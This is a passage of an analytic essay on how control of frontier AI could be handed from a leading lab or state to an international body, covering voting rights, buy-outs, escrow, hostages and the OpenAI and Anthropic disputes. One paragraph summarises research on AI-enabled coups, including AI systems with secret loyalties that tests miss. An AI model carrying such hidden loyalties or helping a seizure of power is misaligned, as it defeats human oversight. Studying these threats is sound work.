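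### Obstruction and compulsion

Delay is often the safest way to obstruct a handoff because it requires no open refusal. If a deal is possible only while the lead is small, an executive could prevent it by drawing out security reviews and missing deadlines for a year while claiming to support it.

Researchers who are hard to replace can threaten to resign. They can also stay but omit their most useful methods from the documentation, which an outsider would struggle to detect. Lawsuits, lobbying and public campaigns can slow the handoff and make it more politically damaging.

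The state can respond with force. Forethought expects a government to take control if a private company is the first to build AGI, since the government has far more hard power and can monitor the company. But the resulting project would be hasty and leave out other countries. Using force could therefore remove a stubborn chief executive but also prevent a handoff to an international body.

The US government might be able to centralise frontier AI development without nationalising anything. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. A government project might use these powers to take so much computing power that nobody else could train frontier models.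 Whether it could do this without the approval of Congress or the courts is disputed.

These powers work much better for acquiring hardware than expertise. American courts do not normally order people to keep working for an employer, and a researcher who stays unwillingly may contribute very little.

AI could make that expertise less important. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people who seize power have always needed other people's cooperation, and that soldiers and officials have sometimes refused. AI systems that could do their work would remove this check. The paper warns about systems loyal to one person, systems with secret loyalties that tests don't reveal, and small groups with exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

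Once AI can do the staff's jobs, a government could use it to push through a handoff over the objections of a laboratory's entire staff, or a chief executive could use it to resist the government with very few allies. Either way, the staff would lose most of their influence. Promises to researchers, like promises to a former leader, are reliable only while somebody needs the people who received them, so researchers who want safeguards in a handoff should bargain for them before AI reaches that point.

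### OpenAI in 2017 and 2023

In 2017, when OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory, its founders argued about handing over power. They had decided that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money. According to emails made public in later litigation, Elon Musk wanted initial control of it and said this would soon change. On 20 September his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman replied that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want such control, but they thought his conduct in the negotiations showed otherwise.

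They also asked Sam Altman, another co-founder, why he wanted so much to be chief executive. Musk said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying with the non-profit, and he left the board in February 2018.

Sutskever and Brockman were asked to accept concentrated power now in return for a promise to dilute it later. They objected on principle, because they feared a dictatorship, but they also stood to lose influence. Readers can't tell from the emails how much each motive mattered. The emails do show that people with the same declared mission could fail to agree on who should control AGI, even before it existed.

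In November 2023 OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. It removed him on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed too. Altman was back by 22 November, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

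A receiving body could be in the same position, with a valid legal claim to a laboratory whose staff are about to leave. The threat was strong because Microsoft had the money and computing power to take on everyone at once. If a handoff covered every large laboratory in a country, the staff would have fewer places to go.

The employees' motives were probably mixed. Their letter accused the directors of lacking the competence and judgement to oversee the company. But a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion was also at risk, and because the letter listed who had signed, anyone who didn't would have stood out.

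### Anthropic and the defence department

Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department in 2026 is the clearest case of a laboratory refusing its own government. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

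On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the threats contradictory, because the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that Claude was essential. He argued that the law did not yet account for what AI could do in surveillance, and that current systems were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

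President Trump didn't wait for the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, and the department then designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the two courts reached opposite results:

- On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic under the first law. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. The judge noted that the department had gone on seeking a contract immediately afterwards, which made little sense if it really feared sabotage.
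- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority attributed the designation to the refused contract term, not to Anthropic's public statements. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this law doesn't require malicious intent, and the dissenting judge held that it does.

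On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse judged that it would probably grant it (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

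There is good evidence that the refusal was principled. Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million and did not ask for more money. It later told the appeals court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. Employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

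A principled refusal can still be a problem for democratic government. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the armed forces can't plan properly if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president. But a government that could override every objection from a laboratory would have lost one of the few checks on its use of AI.

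The dispute concerned contract terms, and Anthropic kept its weights and staff, so the case is only an indirect guide to a handoff. Hegseth also said the department had many other suppliers, which made refusal easier to tolerate. He never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether an American court would let the government compel a laboratory that had no substitute.

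Still, the litigation had lasted more than eight months by late November, longer than the lead Amodei thinks American companies usually have over each other. If a handoff had to happen while a lead was small, a lawsuit that long could prevent it.

The appeals ruling could also make it harder for a laboratory to protect itself after a handoff. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. The government had by then accepted that Anthropic couldn't alter the version in military use. A laboratory that kept some technical control over its systems, so that it could respond if the new owner broke its promises, would presumably look like a greater risk.

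### What might win them over

Immunity matters most to people who fear prosecution, and past offers to rulers show how fragile it can be. According to Krcmaric's *I'll Be Back?*, exile has been the second most common fate of political leaders after office over the past 140 years. It used to be comfortable. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii and Idi Amin of Uganda to a villa in Saudi Arabia, as described in Political Violence at a Glance's *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018). But Krcmaric notes in another paper that Muammar Gaddafi fought to the death in 2011 although several states had offered him sanctuary. Some commentators attribute this to the threat of international prosecution.

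Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, gave up power in 2003 and accepted asylum in Nigeria. In 2006 Nigeria handed him over, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison for his part in the war in Sierra Leone. His victims got justice, but other rulers then had less reason to trust offers of asylum.

An American executive could get firmer protection from a presidential pardon, which a later president can't revoke once the recipient has accepted it. But a pardon covers only past federal offences, so state prosecutors, foreign courts and private lawsuits would remain a threat. Immunity for future conduct would be a mistake, because it would free the people running a dangerous technology from the law.

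Buy-outs suit founders and investors who mainly want money. A court or bank can handle the payment at the moment of transfer, which avoids the deadlock in the earlier example. Agreeing on a price is difficult, since a founder who expects a decisive lead will value the company far above what a sceptical government would pay. Shareholders might instead keep a stake, as in Nick Bostrom's model of widely held ownership.

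A buy-out can also lead an executive to accept a handoff that harms her country. If the executive in the example receives 6 for any handoff, she gains 1 even from one that would leave her country 20 worse off. Tying part of the payment to the receiving body's performance would give her a reason to care about the terms, but she would again have to trust somebody to pay her later. For officials and heads of government, private payments of this kind would be bribes.

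Keeping executives and researchers in their roles preserves their know-how, status and some of their influence. This could be the most attractive offer to someone who cares about the mission. But the receiving body can take away a job's authority and leave only the title, and a chief executive who keeps real power can go on obstructing. A fixed term with defined powers, such as the right to stop a training run on safety grounds, would be easier to enforce than a general promise of influence.

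Objectors also need a procedure that can settle their concerns. For a government-led project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that must resolve safety objections as well as record them. A representative would speak for the objector, who could stay anonymous, and the law would protect whistleblowers. The channel would also help to distinguish objectors' motives, since a researcher worried about safety should be willing to stay if the project fixes the problem.

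A staff vote before the transfer would give the receiving body early warning of a walkout. Employees showed in 2023 that they can effectively veto a decision without a formal vote, but a secret ballot would be more informative than a signed letter. However, employees who own shares have the kind of bias that Jackson and Morelli describe, and a few thousand employees have no obvious right to decide something that affects everyone. The vote could reasonably be advisory. Bonuses for those who stay two years after the transfer could address some of the financial objections, particularly if an independent trustee held the money.

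A company's charter can require it to accept a handoff that meets stated conditions. Investors who bought shares afterwards would know about the requirement, and directors could cite it if they complained. It would be most useful if the company adopted it early, before anyone knew how much they would be giving up. But it would work only if someone could enforce it and shareholders couldn't repeal it when it became expensive. Anthropic has given the power to choose most of its board to a trust whose members own no shares in the company, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had a duty to put the mission before profit, but most of the staff still threatened to leave after the board fired the chief executive.

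## Votes, vetoes and ownership kept by the leader

A leading state can make a handoff safer for itself by keeping some power inside the receiving body. It might keep votes on the governing board, a veto over certain decisions, a share of the profits or a right to leave. These rights raise its enforceable share because the other members would have to break the body's rules to take back what they promised, which a majority could otherwise often do legally.

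In the running example, the leading state will agree to the handoff only if it expects at least 50.5 out of 100 afterward. The receiving body promises it 60, but the leader could secure only 30 if the promise failed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that most members will at some point want to cut the leader's share. If a majority vote is enough to do so, the leader can expect 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45, so it refuses the handoff.

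Now suppose the leader can veto changes to its share, but members who want a cut would ignore the veto 20% of the time. The leader's chance of losing the promised share falls from 50% to 10%. It can then expect 57, so it accepts. If members would ignore the veto more than about 63% of the time, the leader refuses again.

The other members have reasons to dislike each of these rights.

| Right the leader keeps | Why it reassures the leader | Why it worries the others |
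|---|---|---|
| Majority of ordinary votes | Nobody can redirect money or computing time against its wishes | They have joined a project that the leader runs |
| Veto over major decisions | Nobody can rewrite the charter without its consent | It can block penalties for its own violations |
| Ownership stake | It has a legal claim to profits even when it is outvoted | Its wealth may grow faster than theirs |
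| Right to leave | It can resume its own work | It can threaten to leave with the newest models |
| Expiry date | A bad arrangement will end | It may let the arrangement lapse when it is strongest |

A broad veto is the most troublesome. A leader that could block every use of the systems might leave them idle until it got a larger share. If that share exceeded about 66, the others would be worse off than without a handoff. A veto limited to changes in the leader's share of revenue would protect the leader with little harm to the others. A veto over shutting down a dangerous model could be disastrous for everyone.

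### A majority for the United States

A January 2026 proposal by Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, sets out detailed voting rights and includes a draft treaty. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Members would need the project's permission to train very large models outside it.

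Votes would follow ownership:

- The United States would own 52%.
- The eight other founders would own 15% between them.
- Countries "in good standing", which have neither attacked members nor trained very large models without permission, would share 10%.
- Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

Under the draft treaty, most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting the values the AI may have, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

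With 52% of the votes, the United States could settle every ordinary matter alone. It could also block any major decision, because everyone else together would have only 48%. To pass a major decision, it would need another 14.7 percentage points, which is almost all of the other founders' votes, unless it found support outside the founders. Any four founders could also block a major decision by withholding their agreement, however small their shares.

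The draft treaty gives the other founders less protection than MacAskill's summary does. It requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision but leaves out the requirement that the founders separately agree. The eight other founders could not block a major decision by themselves, since their 15% of the votes is well short of a third.

Companies and individuals would receive profits but no votes. If they bought the entire 23%, only 77% of shares would carry votes, and the United States would have 52/77 of the votes cast, or about 67.5%. Under the treaty's wording, it could then pass every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty.

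The shares go on sale in stages. If unsold shares carry no votes, the United States would start with 67.5% of the vote and could rewrite the treaty before any outsider bought in. It would lose this power if voting countries bought more than one of the 23 percentage points for sale, because its 52 points are exactly two-thirds of 78. The draft doesn't make clear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. If it doesn't, the American share at the start would be 52/67, or about 78%.

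Adding the founders' separate agreement to the treaty would close the gap. Requiring two-thirds of all shares, instead of two-thirds of the votes cast, would also close it but could cause deadlock. If companies and individuals owned 23 of every 100 shares, only the other 77 could vote. Supporters of a major decision would need 66.7 of those 77, so opponents with 10.4 could block it.

### How much control the United States would give up

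Even with the gap closed, the United States would give up only part of its control. It would make real concessions, because it could no longer decide alone what values the AI has or when to release it. But it would still control the budget and could apparently start training runs by itself, within a safety policy that needs a two-thirds vote. The draft doesn't define deployment, so an American majority might be able to use an unreleased model inside the project without anyone else's consent, for example to design its successor.

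Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision, so the United States could block any vote to punish it for cheating. MacAskill relies on other measures to restrain it, including encryption keys and shutdown switches shared among the founders. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a copy of the proposal with fuller notes, he assumes the United States would not accept less influence than this, and thinks it might reject the switches too. He also says he has become more doubtful that an international project is desirable.

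So it is mainly the allies who would have to rely on promises. They would stop training very large models of their own in return for 15% of the votes and a promise that the majority will treat them well.

Governments have accepted similar terms before. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the 1964 Intelsat agreement between the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries. The United States had 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%, however many countries joined later. Fourteen important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so these decisions needed some European support.

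For some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not stop them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. They had less at stake than they would with AI, though, because a country that disliked Intelsat's decisions did not have to fear that the satellites would overpower it.

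### Shares in private developers

Foreigners could also buy shares in the companies that build AI, without any transfer to an international body. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more developers, probably American, sell shares to people, pension funds and governments around the world. Rivals such as China could buy them too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The home government could still block dangerous products or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell.

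Investors could own most of such a company but have little control over it. In Bostrom's illustration, the company issues three classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Foreigners buy 90 shares of the first class, while the founders keep nine of the second and one of the third. The foreigners then receive 90% of the profits but have only 90 of the 1,180 votes, or 7.6%. The founders' single 1,000-vote share has more votes than all the other shares combined. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but a company could use the same structure to sell rights to its profits without giving up power.

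His model has practical advantages over a new international organisation because it uses existing company law, needs no treaty and can raise private money. It would also include more people than a project owned by the American government, which would leave out 95.8% of the world's population. But people with no savings would still own nothing directly. Most of the tax would go to the country where the company is based, which gives other governments a reason to prefer something like Intelsat.

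Foreign investors would have to trust the American government, since it could seize the company once it became valuable enough. Bostrom thinks an AI company would be more exposed to this than a defence contractor, because it would make enormous profits and employ few people who might defend it. He suggests several protections:

- The government could make its promises in laws and treaties.
- The company could hold some of its intellectual property through firms overseas.
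- It could put data centres and copies of its model weights abroad.
- Influential Americans could own shares, so that they would lose money if the government seized the company.

Putting enough data centres abroad could make a seizure of the company unprofitable for the American side. Suppose the company's value of 100 lies entirely in its data centres, 30% of which are abroad, and foreigners own 40% of its shares. If the American government seized everything within its reach, other countries would keep the 30 on their territory. The American side would then have 70, which is 10 more than its shareholders owned before. If half of the data centres were abroad, it would have only 50 and would lose 10. In this simple calculation, the American side gains from a seizure if the share of assets abroad is smaller than the share that foreigners own.

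This counts only money, and a government that wanted sole control of the most capable system might accept the financial loss. The copies of the weights in America would still work. Moving more data centres abroad would also make it harder for the government to protect them from spies, so it might object from the start.

American shareholders protect foreign investors less than they seem to, because the government could take only the foreigners' shares. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves without freezing their own citizens' property. A Chinese fund deciding whether to invest in an American AI company would surely take that into account.

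### Changing the rules, leaving and starting again

How secure the leader's rights are depends on how they can be changed. MacAskill's treaty fixes the ownership percentages, so changing them would take an amendment, which the United States could block. If a simple majority could issue new shares instead, the United States could lose this protection. For example, if the project sold five more shares to other countries to pay for a large training run, the American share would fall from 52 in 100 to 52 in 105, just under half. The other members could then issue more shares without American consent until the United States had less than a third of the votes and lost its veto. Intelsat guaranteed the United States a minimum of 50.5%, which protected it against this kind of dilution.

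Making a charter hard to amend also makes its mistakes hard to correct. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls formal amendment of the UN Charter nearly impossible, because any permanent member of the Security Council can block it. Members did enlarge the Council in 1965 but left the veto intact. A charter for an AI project would probably need changing much more often, because its founders would know little about the systems they were regulating. They could make only the clauses that protect members from each other hard to amend, and leave the technical rules easy to change.

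A right to leave is valuable to a leader only if the leader can take assets with it. If an exit clause let the leader keep its data centres and a recent copy of the weights, it could resume its own work more easily, which would raise its enforceable share. MacAskill's draft contains no exit clause. The United States might not need one, since half of the project's computing power would be on its territory, but a smaller member would have nothing to take.

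An exit clause also has to set a notice period. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. Three months might be too short for the other members of an AI project to respond to a departing leader. But if the leader had to wait two years, its chips and models could be out of date when it left. The members might allow a quick exit only after a defined breach, such as a missed payment, but they would have to trust someone to decide whether a breach had occurred.

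An expiry date lets everyone renegotiate, but the outcome depends largely on what happens if they can't agree. MacAskill's draft would replace the first arrangement with a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but it has no provision for a failure to agree. If the old terms continued, the United States could keep its 52% of the votes by refusing every alternative. If the project broke up, the United States would keep the data centres on its territory. Either prospect would put it in a strong position in the talks. A rule that automatically cut its share of the votes to 40% would give it a reason to negotiate, but the others could then gain by stalling.

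Intelsat's members replaced their first agreement with terms that, from 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and began to take management of the system away from the American company Comsat. Forethought explains that in 1964 the United States wanted a quick start and control over the early technical choices, and that everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. The United States may be less willing to promise a similar renegotiation over AI if it expects its lead to grow.

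A promise to review the rules can also go unfulfilled. In 1945, the permanent members of the Security Council answered critics of the veto by agreeing to a clause that allowed a review of the UN Charter after ten years. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Upholding the San Francisco Promise* (2018), the UN took up the promise in 1955 but later abandoned it. The permanent members had little to lose, since the existing rules stayed in force without a review.

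### What Parliament's vote was worth after 1688

The best-known evidence that a ruler can gain by giving other people a vote comes from English history. Early in the seventeenth century, the Crown often borrowed by threatening its lenders and repaid them when it liked. James I took a forced loan of £111,891 in 1604–05, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609.

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters replaced James II with William III and Mary II. From then on the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, and Parliament represented people with money to lose. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, report that government borrowing grew more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697. They argue that lenders lent so much more because they expected the government to repay them now that the Crown could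 no longer change the terms alone.

A ruler's wish to borrow again did not guarantee repayment. North and Weingast point out that a king who might lose his throne in a war cares little about future loans. Some medieval rulers also turned on their lenders once they could borrow from others. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews after Italian merchants began to operate on a larger scale. A receiving body might similarly stop paying its former leader once its own AI could replace the leader's help.

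Later historians have questioned how much the Revolution changed. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, summarizes their objections and defends a different version of the theory. Nathan Sussman, Yishay Yafeh, Gregory Clark and Peter Murrell found no sharp change in interest rates or the protection of property. Patrick O'Brien and Stephan Epstein argue that the important changes were mostly technical and had been building up since the Civil War of the 1640s. *Questioning Credible Commitment*, a 2013 collection by historians and economists, argues that Parliament's backing was only one of several kinds of commitment needed to convince lenders. England was also at war with France for most of those nine years, so part of the extra borrowing reflects greater need.

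Cox thinks the expiry dates on taxes mattered most. Parliament had granted James II most of his revenue for life, but it granted William III the customs duties for six months, then for further terms of six months, one year, four years and five years. Cox estimates that the present value of the income Parliament could cut off rose from 7% of the Crown's annual revenue under James to 69% under William and Mary. Tax receipts had averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685. They more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700, because Parliament was more willing to grant money that it could soon withdraw.

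A leader in AI could copy this by leasing computing power to the receiving body instead of giving it away. Suppose the leader leases out 80% of the body's chips and gives it the other 20% permanently. If revenue *T* ends in *n* years unless Parliament renews it, permanent revenue is *P* and the Crown discounts the future at a rate *r*, Cox's measure is

*T*(1 + *r*)^(−*n*)/(*P* + *T*).

If the lease is of chips instead of revenue and the rate is 10% a year, the leader's power to end the lease is worth 73% of the body's total for a one-year lease and 37% for an eight-year lease. The lease would also have to end before the body could replace the chips, and the leader would have to be able to take them back or switch them off.

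Parliament's votes counted because the Crown needed money from Parliament and did not have full control of armed force. New laws forbade the king to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. As Cox points out, a king who wanted to crush Parliament would have had to break the law early on, which would have given his opponents time to organise.

A breach of the voting rules in an AI project could serve as a similar warning. If the director started a training run that the board had rejected, every member would know that the charter no longer bound the project. The warning would help only members that could still withhold something the project needed or use force. Under MacAskill's plan, the data centres on US territory might therefore protect the United States better than its 52% of the votes.

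A project that could defend itself and supply its own needs could ignore a majority owner as easily as a small one. If the project were certain to ignore the leader's veto whenever it wanted to, the leader in the first example could expect only 45, the same as with no veto.

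## Hostages, escrow and exchange in small steps

A receiving body that could safely ignore its former leader's votes might still keep its promises if it would lose something valuable by breaking them. It could deposit an asset that it forfeits if it breaks a promise. Or the leader could hand over control so gradually that the body always has more to gain from the next instalment than from cheating on the previous one.

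### Hostages in trade

Medieval rulers backed their promises by handing over relatives as hostages. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to business, where companies mostly use such guarantees when one of them makes a specialised investment it can't reverse. For example, a manufacturer may buy machines to make a part that only one customer wants. If the customer cancels, the machines are nearly worthless.

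Williamson (1985) models this case in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the machines cost 10 and making the part costs another 30. The part's value to the customer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the customer can cancel after learning that value.

- Without a hostage, the manufacturer has to charge 50 to break even, because the customer will cancel half the time. The customer turns down parts worth between 30 and 50 to it, although they would be worth making.
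- If the customer forfeits 10 to the manufacturer whenever it cancels, the price falls to 40. The customer then buys whenever the part is worth more than 30, and its average gain rises from 12.5 to 14.5.

The customer therefore gains by putting its own property at risk. A receiving body could gain in the same way by posting a deposit, since the leader might otherwise refuse to hand over control.

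A holder that wants the hostage too much may invent a breach to keep it. Williamson therefore advises a king who loves two daughters equally to send the ugly one as the hostage. Parisi (2017), in *U*, part of a dictionary of law and economics, uses this to distinguish a hostage from collateral. A good hostage is worth much to the giver and little to the holder, whereas collateral is usually worth about the same to both.

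But a hostage that is worthless to its holder can be wasteful. In the example, the manufacturer would have to charge about 45.50, and the customer would lose its 10 about 36% of the time with no benefit to anyone. The customer's average gain would fall to 10.8, less than with no hostage at all. Williamson finds that an ugly princess, a hostage the holder doesn't value, is enough to tell reliable customers from unreliable ones, but that a hostage meant to cover cancellations should be worth as much to the manufacturer as the machines. In a handoff, the choice depends on how often the receiving body would fail for innocent reasons, such as a budget crisis. If the body forfeits the hostage only for deliberate betrayal, and the hostage is large enough to deter that, nobody ever loses it and the ugly princess is safer.

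The holder must also be willing to carry out the threat. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how King Stephen of England held William, the young son of John Marshal, as a hostage. John double-crossed Stephen by bringing in supplies and troops for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons, and Stephen spared William. Friedman concludes that the king had overestimated what the hostage was worth to his father. The king also turned out to be too kind to kill the boy. A leader might likewise hesitate to destroy chips that hospitals in the member states relied on.

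### Putting assets in escrow

In escrow, an independent third party holds an asset and releases it when the agreed conditions are met. The United States and Iran used this arrangement in January 1981, when neither trusted the other to go first. Washington moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Algeria released the money once Iran had freed 52 American hostages, though much of it went to repay Iran's debts to American banks.

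Patell and Guest propose that the United States back its promise of restraint with a deposit of money, other assets or computing power, but they see three difficulties with this.

The first problem is that if the holder had to return the deposit on a fixed date, or when AI reached a certain level, the United States could wait, collect it and then attack. The holder could instead keep the deposit for a long period after AI reached that level, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate. Patell and Guest also suggest a deposit that never has to be returned, because the depositor can go on using it. The United States could house many AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely to train and run models. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

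The size of the deposit is harder to settle, because it has to be worth as much to an aggressive leader as domination, even after AI has multiplied the size of the economy. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government seems unlikely to give up control of the world to recover an artefact, even one as prized as the Declaration of Independence.

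A promise to top up the deposit also has to be credible. The 1981 agreements required Iran to keep a second account, used to pay American claims, above $500 million. The balance fell below that level in 1992 and Iran did not restore it.

Finally, a state with far better AI might take the deposit back by force. Patell and Guest partly address this by suggesting that the holder could destroy the deposit as soon as an attack began, so the attacker would have to strike the holder and the victim at the same time. This might deter an attack, but destroying the deposit would not compensate the victim.

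### Penalties that take effect by default

Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties, which would lock or degrade a state's important assets if there was good evidence that it had attacked. Their precedent is the "snapback" of sanctions in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under the UN Security Council resolution that put the agreement into effect, a participant could report that Iran was seriously failing to comply. UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so let the sanctions return, but could not use its veto to stop them.

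Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025, a few weeks before the right to use it expired. On 19 September, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months also got four votes on 26 September, and they returned that weekend. The mechanism worked as designed even though two permanent members opposed it, but Iran, Russia and China declared the result legally void. Governments still have to enforce an automatic sanction once it takes effect, and a penalty on AI chips would be stronger if the holder could impose it without their help.

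The snapback also protected only one side. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. By then, Iran had sent about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, and the agreement imposed no automatic penalty on the United States. A leader that hands over its AI would be in Iran's position, because it would give up its capability early and then rely on the others to keep rewarding it.

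False alarms are another danger. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback, two years after leaving the deal, and almost all the other Council members ignored it. Patell and Guest are unsure whether an automatic penalty should have an override. A dominant state might use an override to escape punishment, but without one a mistaken or forged signal could do great damage. They also point out that a state could train new AI systems that the penalty didn't cover.

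A threat is more believable if the holder can carry it out a little at a time. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) gives the example of the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who threatened to reveal Louis XV's secret preparations to invade Britain. Publishing everything would have ruined d'Eon too, so at first the king didn't take him seriously. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few scraps of the correspondence, and France gave him an allowance and let him stay in England. Similarly, a leader would be unlikely to destroy an entire data centre over one late payment, but it could switch off 1% of the chips each week until the money arrived.

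### What the receiving body would have to deposit

Patell and Guest designed these devices to restrain a leader, but the same devices could also protect a leader after a handoff. In the running example, the receiving body promises a leading state 60 out of 100, and the leader could enforce 30 of that on its own. The body's members would gain the other 30 by breaking the promise, so a deposit must be worth at least 30 to them to deter a breach.

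A smaller deposit would be enough if it went to the leader. The leader needs 50.5 to agree to the handoff and can already enforce 30, so the deposit needs to be worth only 20.5. The body might break its promise with a deposit that small, but the leader would still do no worse than if it had kept control.

A leader that stood to receive the deposit could also falsely claim a breach. The body would presumably retaliate by cutting the leader's share from 60 to 30, so the leader would gain only if the deposit was worth more than 30 to it. A deposit worth slightly more than 30 to the body and less than 30 to the leader would therefore restrain both. Suitable deposits include chips that run only the body's own software, or a member's gold reserves if the holder would sink them in the sea.

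The most practical deposit is probably Patell and Guest's idea in reverse. The receiving body would keep part of its computing power on the leader's territory and use it remotely. If income is proportional to the number of chips, keeping 30% of them there would put 30 out of an income of 100 at risk. But if the body later doubled its chips by building more in other countries, total income would rise to 200. The body would then gain 60 by breaking its promise and lose only the 30 from the chips on the leader's territory. The charter would have to require that 30% of all new chips also go to the leader's territory, and the leader would have to watch for chips that the body built elsewhere in secret.

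A laboratory that gives control to its own government has no territory where it could hold chips. It would need a foreign bank or state to hold the deposit, and its government might forbid that. A leading state would also have difficulty finding a neutral holder if the receiving body included nearly every country. If the receiving body were a smaller coalition, there would be more outsiders to choose from, but they would have to resist pressure from a group of states with the world's best AI.

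The leader also needs protection for as long as the promise lasts, which may be for ever. This is a reason to use chips as collateral rather than money, since the members can keep using the chips but would have to leave the money unspent.

### Moving control in small steps

Small steps reduce what either side can gain by cheating at any one time. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If one pays first, the other is tempted not to pay. If both pay in many small instalments, either can stop as soon as the other does and lose only one instalment.

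Schwarz and Sonin apply similar reasoning to a country that wants to buy off a potential attacker. A single large payment gives the attacker no reason to stay peaceful afterward, but a stream of payments does, because the attacker would lose the later ones by going to war. The stream can prevent war even if each payment makes the attacker stronger. In one of their examples, war would be worth 1 a year to an attacker that had received nothing, and up to 2 a year to one strengthened by payments. The payments then rise over time but level off at about 1.62 a year.

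This result depends on each side minding every extra loss equally. If the paying country can bear small losses but dreads large ones, it may prefer fighting at once, while it is still strong, to facing rising payments later. For the same reason, a leading state that could accept losing half of its control but not nine-tenths might refuse even the first small step.

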